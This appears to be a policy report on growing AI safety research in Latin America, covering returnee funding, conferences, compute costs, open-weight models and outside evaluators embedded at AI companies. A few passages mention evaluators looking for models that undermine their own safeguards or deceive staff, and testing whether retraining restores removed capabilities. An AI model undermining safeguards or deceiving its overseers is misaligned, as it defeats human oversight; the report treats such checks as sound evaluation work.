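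A Latin American AI safety researcher may therefore do more good by returning to a city with few foreign contacts than to Buenos Aires, where BAISH already has several. But the city must have researchers whom the returnee can introduce to contacts abroad. About a quarter of the AITRP returnees dropped out of the study because their institutions were too small or had nobody publishing in a related field. A provincial university with a dozen machine-learning researchers, none of whom knows anyone in AI safety, would be close to ideal.

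### Getting people to come home

AITRP tried to bring trainees back by funding their first research at home, using visa restrictions and formal return agreements, and selecting people who were likely to return. Njoroge reports a Fogarty study in which return rates varied by country and were lowest among trainees from India (31%) and China (64%). The length of training did not seem to affect whether trainees returned.

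The US government's Fulbright programme pays for foreign students to study in America. By law, fellows must then spend two years at home before they can apply for an American work visa or permanent residence. Kahn and MacGarvie compared 249 Fulbright fellows in science and engineering with 249 similar foreign students who were free to stay. Fellows from low-income countries published fewer papers than their counterparts, but scientists in their home countries cited each paper more than three times as often. In the published version of the study, Kahn and MacGarvie (2016) conclude that the requirement mainly benefits countries with weak science.

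The rule may not account for the whole difference, because fellows do not appear to be a random selection of students, as Kahn and MacGarvie acknowledge in *Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation*. The people sent home under the rule also give up some of their research. Brazil and Argentina have much stronger science than the countries that gained most, but even they are starting with almost nothing in AI safety.

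South Korea attracted people with jobs instead. In February 1966, its government founded the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST). With help from the Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation, KIST listed Korean scientists and engineers around the world and urged them to apply, according to Financial News (2026). One interviewee told Financial News that President Park Chung Hee gave the early recruits apartments and paid them two to three times a professor's salary. This was still less than they could earn abroad.

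The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) shows that a poor country can recruit its emigrants, but nobody has a good estimate of how much KIST added to Korean science. It had the president's personal support and American money, provided partly because South Korea was sending troops to Vietnam. A small AI safety group can copy KIST's list of emigrants more easily than the apartments it offered recruits, because a list costs almost nothing to make.

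China paid more, offering younger scientists in its Thousand Talents programme a bonus of about $75,000 and up to $460,000 in research funding. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* reports that those who accepted had ranked around the top 15% for publications, compared with the top 10% for those who declined. Many of those who accepted had been working in other people's laboratories with little grant money of their own. After returning to China with generous support, they published more than their peers who had stayed abroad.

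A funder would do best to make an offer early in a researcher's career. Gaulé (*Who comes back and when?*) followed 1,460 foreign academics at American research universities and found that those who went home did so early in their careers. They also responded to changes in average income at home. Thorn and Holm-Nielsen (*International Mobility of Researchers and Scientists*, 2006) argue that returnees need a reasonable salary, but the quality of the research environment and the chance of professional recognition matter more.

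Argentina already has a programme, RAICES, that has helped returning scientists pay their moving costs. A moving grant is of little use without a job in Argentina, and CONICET has halted its yearly intake of researchers. For AI safety, a foundation could offer three years' salary, totalling $108,000 at the rate BAISH budgets for senior staff, plus $20,000 a year for research. The total of $168,000 is more than AITRP spent on each trainee, but it would pay for three years of work at home rather than a year of study in America.

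The returnee would also need work that can continue at home. Kreimer, writing about Latin America, criticizes governments for sending young scientists abroad without asking how they will use their new skills when they return. Someone who spends a year testing a company's unreleased models may not be able to continue that work in Córdoba, while someone who learns to design tests for open-weight models can.

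### Where BAISH members have gone

BAISH wants to prepare Argentines for AI safety jobs "be it locally or abroad", so it does not treat emigration as a failure. The full-time jobs its members have found may not require leaving Argentina, since employers such as Apart Research have staff in many places.

The 20 members who went on to outside fellowships and training programmes have not necessarily emigrated either. BAISH lists about 25 places on these programmes, so some members probably had more than one. About half of the places were in ML4Good's bootcamps or SPAR's online projects. Four were in MARS, a mentoring programme, and two in ARENA, a course in technical skills. These programmes give members foreign contacts, with little risk that the members will leave for good unless a job abroad follows.

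BAISH also lists positions held by people connected with it, including a professorship at the University of Buenos Aires, a postdoctoral post at Oxford, and jobs at MIRI (a research institute in Berkeley) and the Institute for Progress (an American think tank). The list shows that the group has useful contacts in several hubs. However, BAISH has not published how many of these people it trained or where they live, so the list does not show whether Buenos Aires is gaining or losing researchers.

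Nobody appears to have published a causal study of emigration or return in AI safety. A yearly survey of former students could ask where they live, whether they still work on safety, and how much time they give to the group that trained them.

### What emigrants can do from abroad

AISAR, which grew out of Agustín Martinez Suñé's fellowship abroad, is the best-documented example of foreign experience leading to an initiative at home. One case cannot show how often this happens, but a count of emigrants would miss this kind of benefit.

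Most emigrants will do something smaller, such as giving a talk, supervising a project or writing a paper with someone at home. Talks reach the most people. BAISH's monthly events draw 50 to 80, about half of them newcomers. A joint paper takes months and may involve only one student, but that student learns how an experienced researcher chooses a question and deals with a failed experiment.

The AITRP results suggest that introductions deserve more attention than they usually get. An emigrant at a London laboratory might spend ten minutes recommending a student's results to the colleague best placed to use them, whereas the student would otherwise have to write to a stranger. Emigrants can do this without moving back, although the African evidence mostly concerns people who did. Someone who has been away for ten years may also no longer know which students are good.

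There is less evidence for mentoring at a distance. Lyons describes a programme in which researchers at Cornell University guide junior African scholars through a research project. Early results suggest that the scholars' papers attract more citations than those of similar applicants, with no fall in the number of papers. For programmes that mentor African students through applications to foreign graduate schools, Lyons found encouraging anecdotes but no robust causal evidence.

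Lyons proposes testing such programmes by choosing at random among the best applicants, then tracking where they move, whom they work with and whether they study problems that matter at home. BAISH is too small for this, but SPAR could allocate some places by lottery among equally good applicants from outside the hubs and compare the winners and losers two years later.

### Whether remote jobs change the choice

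According to Batista and colleagues, top academic achievers from five countries earned on average between $35,000 and $79,000 a year more after they migrated. A remote job offers part of that gain to someone who would rather stay near family. Argentina's time zone also suits remote work, since Buenos Aires is three or four hours behind London and four or five ahead of San Francisco.

A member with a remote job is clearly better for a local group than one who has left. The remote worker can still teach on Friday afternoons, meet newcomers and introduce them to colleagues in a hub. But someone who works alone at home lacks the local colleagues that the AITRP returnees had, an average of 14 in related fields at the same institution. A desk at the university's computer science institute would put a remote researcher among people who could benefit from the researcher's contacts in the hub.

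Remote jobs also make local posts harder to fill. BAISH budgets $36,000 a year for a senior organiser. If a foreign employer offers that person $80,000 to work remotely, BAISH may lose its organiser even though they stay in Buenos Aires. The new employer also decides what they work on, and may have no interest in keeping a local course going.

Employers could offset some of this by letting remote staff spend half a day a week on a local group. For someone earning $80,000 a year, that would cost the employer about $8,000 a year. BAISH would have to pay $18,000 a year for a half-time operations lead, who would work more hours but might not know anyone at a laboratory in London.

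## Conferences, schools and research visits

Researchers who stay in Latin America can still meet foreign colleagues by attending a conference or summer school, or by visiting another laboratory for a few weeks. These trips are expensive for a student on AISAR's $600 a month, and most machine-learning papers are free online, so a trip is worthwhile only if it offers something that reading does not.

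Newcomers hope to find collaborators and get their work noticed. They can also pick up unwritten standards, such as which kinds of result experienced researchers distrust. Even a short meeting can lead to collaboration. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, describes an experiment at Harvard Medical School that randomly assigned researchers to small rooms to discuss a grant. Researchers were 75% more likely to apply with someone from their own room than with someone from another.

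### The meeting that Hurricane Isaac cancelled

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on August 30, as Hurricane Isaac approached. The programme was already public, so economists had a list of the people who would have met.

Campos and colleagues followed 17,467 academics listed on the 2009 to 2012 programmes of this meeting and a similar one in the Midwest. They used difference-in-differences to compare how often people on the same programme later wrote a paper together, leaving out pairs already presenting a joint paper. On average, 15.6% of those listed later wrote with someone else on the programme. The cancellation reduced this by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%.

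| Later wrote a paper with someone on the programme who was | Average | Effect of the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| At another institution | 12.1% | −2.2 points |
| At the same institution | 5.8% | no clear change |
| Presenting on the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5 points |
| Presenting on a different theme | 12.8% | no clear change |
| A new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9 points |
| An existing co-author | 3.4% | no clear change |

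The meeting seems mainly to have helped people find new collaborators at other universities. The result for themes is less reliable, because when Campos and colleagues counted only people who were almost certain to have attended, the estimated loss was half as large and could have been due to chance.

Papers by pairs who missed the chance to meet appeared in journals ranked about five places lower. However, the academics on the cancelled programme did not clearly publish less overall. They appear to have found other co-authors, more often within their existing circles.

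About 4,200 people were on the 2012 programme, so roughly 100 of them missed out on a collaboration because of the hurricane. Assuming a trip costs $1,500, that works out to $62,500 for each person who gains a co-author by going. Conferences have other benefits, but a group that sends three students to one should not expect them to find collaborators there.

In a companion study, *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2020) collected 29,142 papers from the same two meetings and looked up citations for about half of them. Presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited at least once by about three percentage points after two years and five after four. The four-year gain is large, given that only 14.5% of papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited by then, but it is uncertain, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 11 points.

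The gains were clearest for authors outside the ten highest-ranked universities and for those with no earlier publications. Their extra citations did not come mainly from people at the conference. De Leon and McQuillin infer that presenting and getting comments helped these authors improve their papers, or finish them at all. Better-known authors gained citations from people in their own session, which looks more like the effect of advertising a paper than of improving it.

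This is encouraging for a student in Buenos Aires with a first paper, but 81% of the people in the collaboration study worked in the United States. Only 557 of the pairs who published together were in different countries, too few for a clear result. The political scientists were also presenting drafts, and every session had a discussant to comment on the papers. Papers in the main programme of a machine-learning conference are usually finished, so comments come too late to change much. Workshops accept work in progress, which makes them more like the political scientists' sessions.

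On the other hand, an American who missed the New Orleans meeting could go to the Midwest one in April, while a researcher in La Paz might have no other chance that year. The benefit could therefore be larger for people far from the hubs. The studies are good evidence that conferences help newcomers, but they don't show how much a conference would help a newcomer from Bolivia.

### Repeated visits to Trieste

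The Pakistani physicist Abdus Salam went home to Lahore in 1951, found almost nobody there to discuss his research with, and left for Cambridge three years later. In 1964 he founded the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, Italy, partly so that others would not have to choose between working in isolation and leaving home.

Associates of ICTP keep their posts at home and visit the centre in Trieste several times. Under the terms in ICTP's *Regular Associates*, scientists aged 36 to 45 get three fares over six years for visits of 30 to 60 days, up to 180 days in total.

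The programme has shrunk. Physics Today's *From Beijing to Kigali, ICTP makes itself at home* counted 407 active Associates in 2014, while a later ICTP presentation, apparently from 2023, gives 244. They made 144 visits that year. The Simons Foundation, an American philanthropy, funds some Associates to bring students. The foundation's *10 Years of Supporting the Advancement of Physicists Worldwide* (2024) reports that its own scheme at the centre has supported 71 researchers from 20 countries.

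UNESCO, which administers the centre, commissioned a review of the centre's work from 2012 to 2023. *Evaluation of the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP)* (Perez, Blas and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the Associates programme was reducing scientific isolation, based mainly on what Associates said in group discussions. Senior Associates also said they had been able to do more for their own institutions when the centre could also fund visits by their students.

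The review also surveyed 1,327 former students and fellows, of whom 40% replied. Among former students with regular jobs, 64% had returned to their home countries. Perez and colleagues took this as confirmation that the centre reduces brain drain, but they did not compare these students with similar ones who never went to Trieste. The figure leaves out those still studying, almost 80% of whom were abroad. The survey did not include Associates, though the centre was planning a separate study of them with a United Nations University institute in Maastricht.

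Latin Americans have used the centre heavily. Between 2012 and 2023, 46 scientists from Argentina and 34 from Brazil took part in the Associates programme or a similar one for doctoral students. Only India sent more than Argentina.

### The São Paulo branch

ICTP has also tried to replicate its model through partner institutes in Brazil, Rwanda, China and Mexico. The clearest success is the one in São Paulo, which ICTP set up with São Paulo State University and FAPESP, the state research foundation. According to Perez and colleagues, it does high-quality research, organises events for the region and runs its own Associates programme.

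The other three have done less well as regional centres. Administrative problems have held back the institute in Rwanda, and the one in China does research without working with ICTP in Trieste or centres in other countries. The Mexican institute, at the University of Chiapas, never became active enough to have much effect. ICTP's staff count two of the four partnerships as successes and say results depend largely on the host's capacity and commitment.

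São Paulo's host had a large university and a foundation with a guaranteed share of state tax revenue. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that an AI safety organisation in London should be wary of opening a branch in a city where no local institution will pay for part of it. Asking an established institute to host a two-week school on AI safety would be cheaper, since it already has lecture rooms and staff who can arrange travel.

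### Machine-learning conferences in Africa and Latin America

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the main machine-learning conferences. Until 2019 it met mostly in North America. The 2020 conference was planned for Addis Ababa but moved online because of the pandemic. ICLR first met in Africa in May 2023, in Kigali, Rwanda.

ICLR 2023, in Kigali, had 3,758 participants (ICLR, 2026). A local attendee's blog post, *ICLR 2023*, reports 261 registrations from Africa, compared with 16 at the previous in-person conference, in New Orleans. Africans therefore made up about 7% of participants, up from 0.6%. Africans also helped to run the conference. The South African research group DSFSI (2023) reported that its head, Vukosi Marivate, was one of the programme chairs and had spent a year helping to plan it. Chairs oversee the selection of papers, so they see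 how a field applies its unwritten standards, and that experience probably lasts longer than anything an ordinary participant learns in a week.

When ICLR met in Rio de Janeiro in April 2026, 7,054 people came in person and 2,900 took part online. Brazil had 377 participants, less than 4% of the total, while the United States had 2,375. No other Latin American country had more than 200. ICLR has not published earlier figures for Brazil, so it is hard to say how many of the 377 took part because the conference was nearby.

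Nobody appears to have counted papers by Rwandan or Brazilian authors before and after these conferences. Such a count would show better than attendance figures whether a visiting conference builds research capacity. ICLR papers list their authors' affiliations, so a student could do the count in a few weeks.

In 2025 NeurIPS met in San Diego and added a second site in Mexico City, which ran at the same time. NeurIPS said it was responding to rapid growth and to some people's trouble getting visas. NeurIPS (2025) recorded 463 people in Mexico City and about 24,500 in San Diego. The Mexico City site offered much of the same programme in real time and a chance to meet Latin American researchers. But most of the people a student from Guadalajara might have hoped to meet were in San Diego, and a video link does little to help someone find a collaborator.

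### Regional schools

Africans and Latin Americans also run their own meetings. The Deep Learning Indaba began in Johannesburg in 2017. It brings African machine-learning researchers together for about a week of teaching and talks, usually once a year and in a different city each time. Volunteers hold smaller events called IndabaX in individual countries, and one was part of the Kigali conference. Khipu, the closest Latin American equivalent, met in Montevideo in 2019 and 2023 and in Santiago in 2025.

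A newer meeting, the Summit of AI in Latin America (SALA), took place in Quito in March 2026. *SALA 2026* (Nanton, 2026) describes four days of talks and posters, with about 60 people in the group photograph. Nanton presented a project to remove identifying details from patients' records in Buenos Aires, and valued comments from people working on similar problems elsewhere. The sessions included a talk on how developers train language models after the initial stage, and a panel on whether Latin America needs its own large models.

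A shy newcomer can talk to most of the people at a four-day meeting of 60, but such a meeting has fewer experts than a larger one. None of these regional meetings appears to have published a study comparing its participants' later careers with those of similar people who did not attend.

### Safety events at these conferences

Safety researchers often arrange their own meetings around the big conferences, but the best-known examples are in rich countries. In April 2025, when ICLR was in Singapore, more than 100 researchers met there to discuss priorities for AI safety, which led to the first Singapore Consensus. FAR.AI, a Californian research organisation, held an alignment workshop in San Diego just before NeurIPS that December.

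There seems to be no comparable public record of safety meetings in Kigali, Rio or Mexico City, although the ordinary conference programmes did include relevant work. One of the two papers that won ICLR's top award in Rio evaluated language models and found that they did 39% worse, on average, when users gave instructions over several messages instead of all at once. A student could learn a lot from meeting the researchers behind such a paper, but would have to find them among thousands of attendees.

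A local group could improve the odds cheaply by holding a one-day safety meeting just before the next conference in its region. Visiting researchers would already be nearby, so the group would not have to pay for their flights. The June 2026 hackathon showed that organisers in many of these cities can find a venue and fill it.

### Visas and travel costs

Canada refused visas to dozens of African researchers who wanted to attend NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. Neither NeurIPS nor ICLR appears to publish regular figures on refusals, and surveys of attendees miss the people who could not get a visa.

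The procedure is also hard on people with little money. According to NeurIPS's *Visa Information 2025*, applicants had to buy an in-person registration before they could generate an invitation letter. They could cancel if they did not get the visa, but they still had to pay first. ICLR (2026) had the same rule for letters.

Latin Americans may need a visa even for a conference in Latin America. In 2025 Mexico required visas from most Brazilians, Peruvians and Ecuadorians unless they already had one for the United States or certain other rich countries. Many of the people the Mexico City site might have helped most therefore still had to apply for a visa. Rio was easier for Argentines, who can enter Brazil with an identity card.

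Price can keep people away even when they live in the host city. The blogger in Kigali attended only two of the five days, partly because of the price and work. For its Rio conference, ICLR offered students and other early-career contributors free registration, up to six hotel nights, or both.

### Which kind of meeting to pay for

The Hurricane Isaac studies provide the strongest evidence, but they concern an annual conference in a rich country. They support paying for newcomers to present unfinished work and get comments on it, which a regional school can also arrange. A school that costs $300 a head would be as good value as a $1,500 trip if it were a fifth as effective, but nobody has measured whether it is.

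Repeated visits have a long record, but the evidence for them is weaker because it comes mostly from the people who made them. Research on scientists who trained abroad offers some indirect support. United Nations University's *Brain drain brain bridges* reports that when these scientists' colleagues formed new foreign partnerships, the partnerships depended almost entirely on the scientist who had trained abroad staying in the team. This conflicts with the African studies, in which returnees' introductions seemed to work without the returnees. If the newer finding applies more widely, a contact made in one week will often fade, and it makes sense to pay the same person to go back.

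The evidence is weakest for a single large visiting conference. ICLR's meeting in Kigali shows that moving a conference can bring in many more local participants that year, but not that they publish more afterwards. ICLR has since met in Vienna, Singapore and Rio. Researchers should make the most of such a conference when it comes, but a safety funder has little reason to spend money on attracting one.

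Repeated visits seem the best option for someone who already has a university post in Buenos Aires or São Paulo. Three visits to the same group in London would cost $18,000, assuming $6,000 each, which is about a tenth of the $168,000 needed to bring one researcher home for three years. Six years is a long time in AI, but the schedule could be shorter. ICTP's *Associate Programme* describes a version for Arab researchers with up to three visits in three years. Most people in Latin American AI safety have no university post to return to between visits, so a regional school is more realistic for them.

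## Access to computing power and AI models

A student in Buenos Aires who cannot afford a trip to London can still test an AI system from home. Her access to resources limits what she can find out, because a project may require a credit card, a rented processor, a data centre or a company's permission.

### What each kind of work costs

The cheapest safety work needs only paid access to a model, through the same services that businesses use. The tester sends questions over the internet and records the answers. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. If answers cost $25 per million tokens and average 1,000 tokens each, asking a model 1,000 questions costs about $25. Asking five models each question four times costs about $500. Tests of agents cost more, because an agent may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task.

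Other experiments need a model's parameters and a few processors to run it on. With these, researchers can study the model's internal workings, retrain it or try to remove its safeguards. Nvidia's H200 is a common processor for this work. Renting one for 100 hours, which is enough for many experiments on small models, costs $300 at an assumed rate of $3 an hour.

Some questions require training a model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and found that the models largely stayed ignorant of the subject when someone later tried to teach it to them. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so an H200 doing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 16,000 hours, which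 would cost $47,000.

The most restricted work needs a laboratory's unreleased models. No company sells access to these, so the main expense is the evaluators' time.

| What the work needs | Example | Rough cost | Compared with a local budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | 1,000 questions, five models, four times each | $500 | Most of an AISAR scholar's monthly stipend |
| Weights and one processor | 100 hours on an H200 | $300 | Half a monthly stipend |
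| Weights and eight processors | One month, day and night | $17,500 | About a sixth of a $100,000 FONDECYT grant |
| Training a small model | One *Deep Ignorance* model | $47,000 | About half a FONDECYT grant |
| Training a large model | Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (7 million processor-hours) | $21 million | 210 FONDECYT grants |
| Unreleased models | Six people for four months, at $200,000 a year each | $400,000 | Four FONDECYT grants, plus the company's consent |

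These estimates depend on prices that change often, and a project usually has several failed runs before a good one. Even so, a student can afford a surprising amount of computing. The gap with the hubs is largest in the middle of the table. A MATS fellow's computing budget would rent three or four H200s continuously. AISAR's first grant left about $9,200 per scholar, which would rent one H200 for about four months, with nothing left for staff.

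### Where the processors are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 large AI computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity as of March 2025, and the shares may have changed because companies have built a great deal since then. Most of Latin America's AI processors are in Brazil.

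The location and ownership of computing hardware hardly matter for small experiments, since someone in Montevideo can rent a processor in Virginia within minutes. The bill is in dollars, however, so it becomes more expensive when the peso falls. Location and ownership matter more when a government or company decides who may use the hardware.

### What open-weight models allow

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. The gap does little harm to much safety work, because experiments such as those on how retraining weakens safeguards seldom need the latest model.

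Models of this class are too big to run on a laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes. An H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes four of them, and running it comfortably takes more. A student could rent eight H200s for a day for $576, and a university department could rent them for a month.

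Outsiders can also use the weights to test a developer's precautions. Suppose a company says that it removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data. A group in Córdoba could measure how much further training it takes to restore the missing skill. If an afternoon of training is enough, the precaution is weak, and other developers should know. The group would have to withhold the details of the training, since attackers could use them.

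Open weights also let researchers far from the hubs read all of a model's written reasoning, which companies often hide or summarise. Researchers can keep an identical copy of the model and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may retire or alter its model halfway through a study.

The main weakness is that a result from one model may not hold for another. For example, feature steering reduced accuracy more in Sprejer's small model than in the larger one. Someone who wants to know how a particular closed model behaves has to test that model.

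### The June 2026 export order

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the order as covering people "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An Argentine safety researcher would have lost access whether they had stayed in Argentina or moved to San Francisco.

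Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available elsewhere.

The shutdown covered the weekend of the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, so none of the teams could have used either model. They had other models to work with, and could change plans for a weekend project more easily than a doctoral student could halfway through a year of tests on Fable 5.

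The government has since set up a framework for reviewing top models before release but has not published the framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is not known whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until that is clear, a research group abroad would be wise to also run its main tests on at least one open-weight model, because no government can recall a file already on the group's own disk.

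### Evaluators inside the companies

A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst problems could appear in that period. Checking for them requires access to the unreleased model and often to records of its training. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting a few outside evaluators to their offices for this purpose.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, the Berkeley testing organisation. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can remove confidential details.

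METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

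A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), because the redacted material could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A volunteer group in Bogotá has little chance of seeing evidence that a parliamentary committee in a G7 country has to argue for.

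OpenAI gives narrower access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has the longest published stay, with six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safeguards.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms of access. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a few models, at least one of them internal, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each person beforehand, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. OpenAI covers computing and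 workspace but pays Transluce nothing. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the four evaluators can see the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the scheme because nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but agreed that it falls short of the promise, which seems fair.

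Companies understandably admit so few people because each visitor could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model, and each team takes up the time of the company's own researchers. This favours evaluators the companies already know. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. None of the seven organisations the two companies have named is headquartered in Latin America or Africa.

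Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. At BAISH's rate of $3,000 a month per person, six people for four months would cost $72,000, excluding flights and San Francisco rent. A foundation could easily pay that. But the six would also need visas, the company's approval and a record of finding things that others had missed.

Even governments depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would withhold new ones. On December 3, a minister told Parliament in a written answer (*USA*, 2026) that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both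 accounts can be true if the institute tests most of these models but not all.

### What outsiders can still check

Outsiders need more access to check some claims about AI models than others. Anyone with $500 and suitable precautions can test a company's claim that its released model refuses, in Spanish as well as English, to explain how to make a nerve agent. To test a claim that nobody can easily remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, an outsider needs the weights. Only someone with access to a company's internal records can check its claim that an unreleased model never tried to deceive staff during internal use.

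Evaluators with the most access also accept the most restrictions. Transluce has information about OpenAI's models that a researcher in São Paulo cannot get, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and limits what Transluce can publish. The researcher in São Paulo is certainly less informed, but may be more independent because they can choose any question and publish any answer.

An outside research group and an evaluator embedded in an AI company could help each other. A group in São Paulo, for example, could write 500 test questions, give half to the evaluator and keep the rest secret. The evaluator would run its half on a model before release, and the group would run the other half afterwards through ordinary paid access. If the model passes about 80% of the questions, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven percentage points between the two scores. A bigger gap would suggest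 that the company had changed the model in between or that one of the tests had gone wrong. This would cost the group a few hundred dollars at most, and no one from São Paulo would have to enter the company's offices. The company would have to allow the earlier score to be published.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A group outside the hubs can develop both without anyone's permission, and would need them anyway if a company ever gave it access to its models.

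### Chile's share of the telescopes

Chile has been in a comparable position before, in astronomy. Its northern deserts have some of the clearest, driest skies in the world, and since the 1960s foreign organisations have built observatories there that Chile could not have afforded. Astronomers at Chilean institutions now get a guaranteed share of the observing time, usually 10%.

Chile did not at first get guaranteed telescope time at every observatory it hosted. The European Southern Observatory (ESO) signed its first agreement with Chile in 1963, without a guaranteed share for Chileans. By the 1990s, ESO was building its Very Large Telescope on Mount Paranal and was in disputes over the land and its own legal immunity. A new agreement in 1995 gave Chilean astronomers up to 10% of the time on ESO's telescopes, provided their proposals were good enough, and yearly funding for Chilean astronomy.

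Chile's share of telescope time belongs to institutions rather than citizens, so a German astronomer who takes a job in Santiago can apply for it. Chilean universities can therefore offer recruits something that richer universities cannot match. Astronomy in Chile grew from a few dozen researchers to several hundred in the decades that followed. The economy and the science budget were also growing, so the telescopes don't explain all of the increase, but Chile would probably have attracted fewer astronomers without them.

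Chile could bargain over telescopes because the Atacama Desert can't be moved. An AI company can serve Chilean customers from Texas and build its next data centre in whichever country demands the least. Latin American governments can still offer cheap clean power, public contracts and a lot of users. Brazil is one of ChatGPT's three largest markets, according to OpenAI (2026). Once built, a data centre is also as hard to move as a telescope, so a government that did not bargain at the start may get another chance when the owner wants to expand.

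### What the current deals offer researchers

On November 17, 2026, Chile's science ministry signed an agreement with OpenAI called OpenAI for Chile. The two sides will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork and training civil servants, and startups may get advice and mentoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). The agreement is not binding and commits nobody to invest or buy anything. OpenAI says a US Commerce Department programme to promote American AI abroad supports it. Five months earlier, the same department had cut Chileans off from Anthropic's best models.

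Public debate in Chile has been about data. Cooperativa's *Datos estatales* (2026) reports that the agreement does not give OpenAI access to state databases. It also quotes the researcher Claudia López on the risk that later contracts could concentrate citizens' information with a single supplier. Chilean researchers' access to computing power and AI models seems to have had much less attention.

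| Arrangement | What it offers | Guaranteed time or access for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign telescopes in Chile | Observatories on Chilean land | Yes, usually 10% of observing time |
| OpenAI for Chile (November 2026) | Help for civil servants and startups | None announced |
| OpenAI's Brazilian office (August 2026) | Commercial services, with a general promise to work with researchers | None announced |
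| Stargate Argentina (proposed October 2025) | A large data centre | None announced |
| Latam-GPT (February 2026) | An open regional model | The model itself, but no announced share of processor time for safety work |

The data centre is the closest match to a telescope. OpenAI's *Argentina's AI opportunity* (2025) describes it as a project led by Sur Energy, and press reports at the time put its capacity at up to 500 megawatts. Demanding a 10% share would be unrealistic, and the country's safety researchers could use only a small part of it. But 0.1% would be half a megawatt, enough for about 250 processors if each needs two kilowatts including cooling. That is more than twice the number in the new cluster at Chile's University of Tarapacá, which has 96 H200s and a projected investment of $10 million, according to WIRED's *Latam-GPT*.

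Tarapacá's cluster is partly for training Latam-GPT, a language model built on text from Latin America. Chile's AI centre, CENIA, led the work with more than 30 institutions in eight countries, according to AP's *Chile launches open-source AI model designed for Latin America*. At the launch, President Gabriel Boric said it was "strategic and urgent" for the region to take part in developing AI, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.

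Latam-GPT gives researchers a model whose internals they can study, and experience in training one, which few people in the region have. It does not bring them near the frontier. Training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would have taken 96 such processors more than eight years. The Brazilian researcher who mapped the region's safety work found no systematic safety tests of Latam-GPT. A local group could run some for a few thousand dollars, and Latam-GPT's developers would be easier to reach than Moonshot's.

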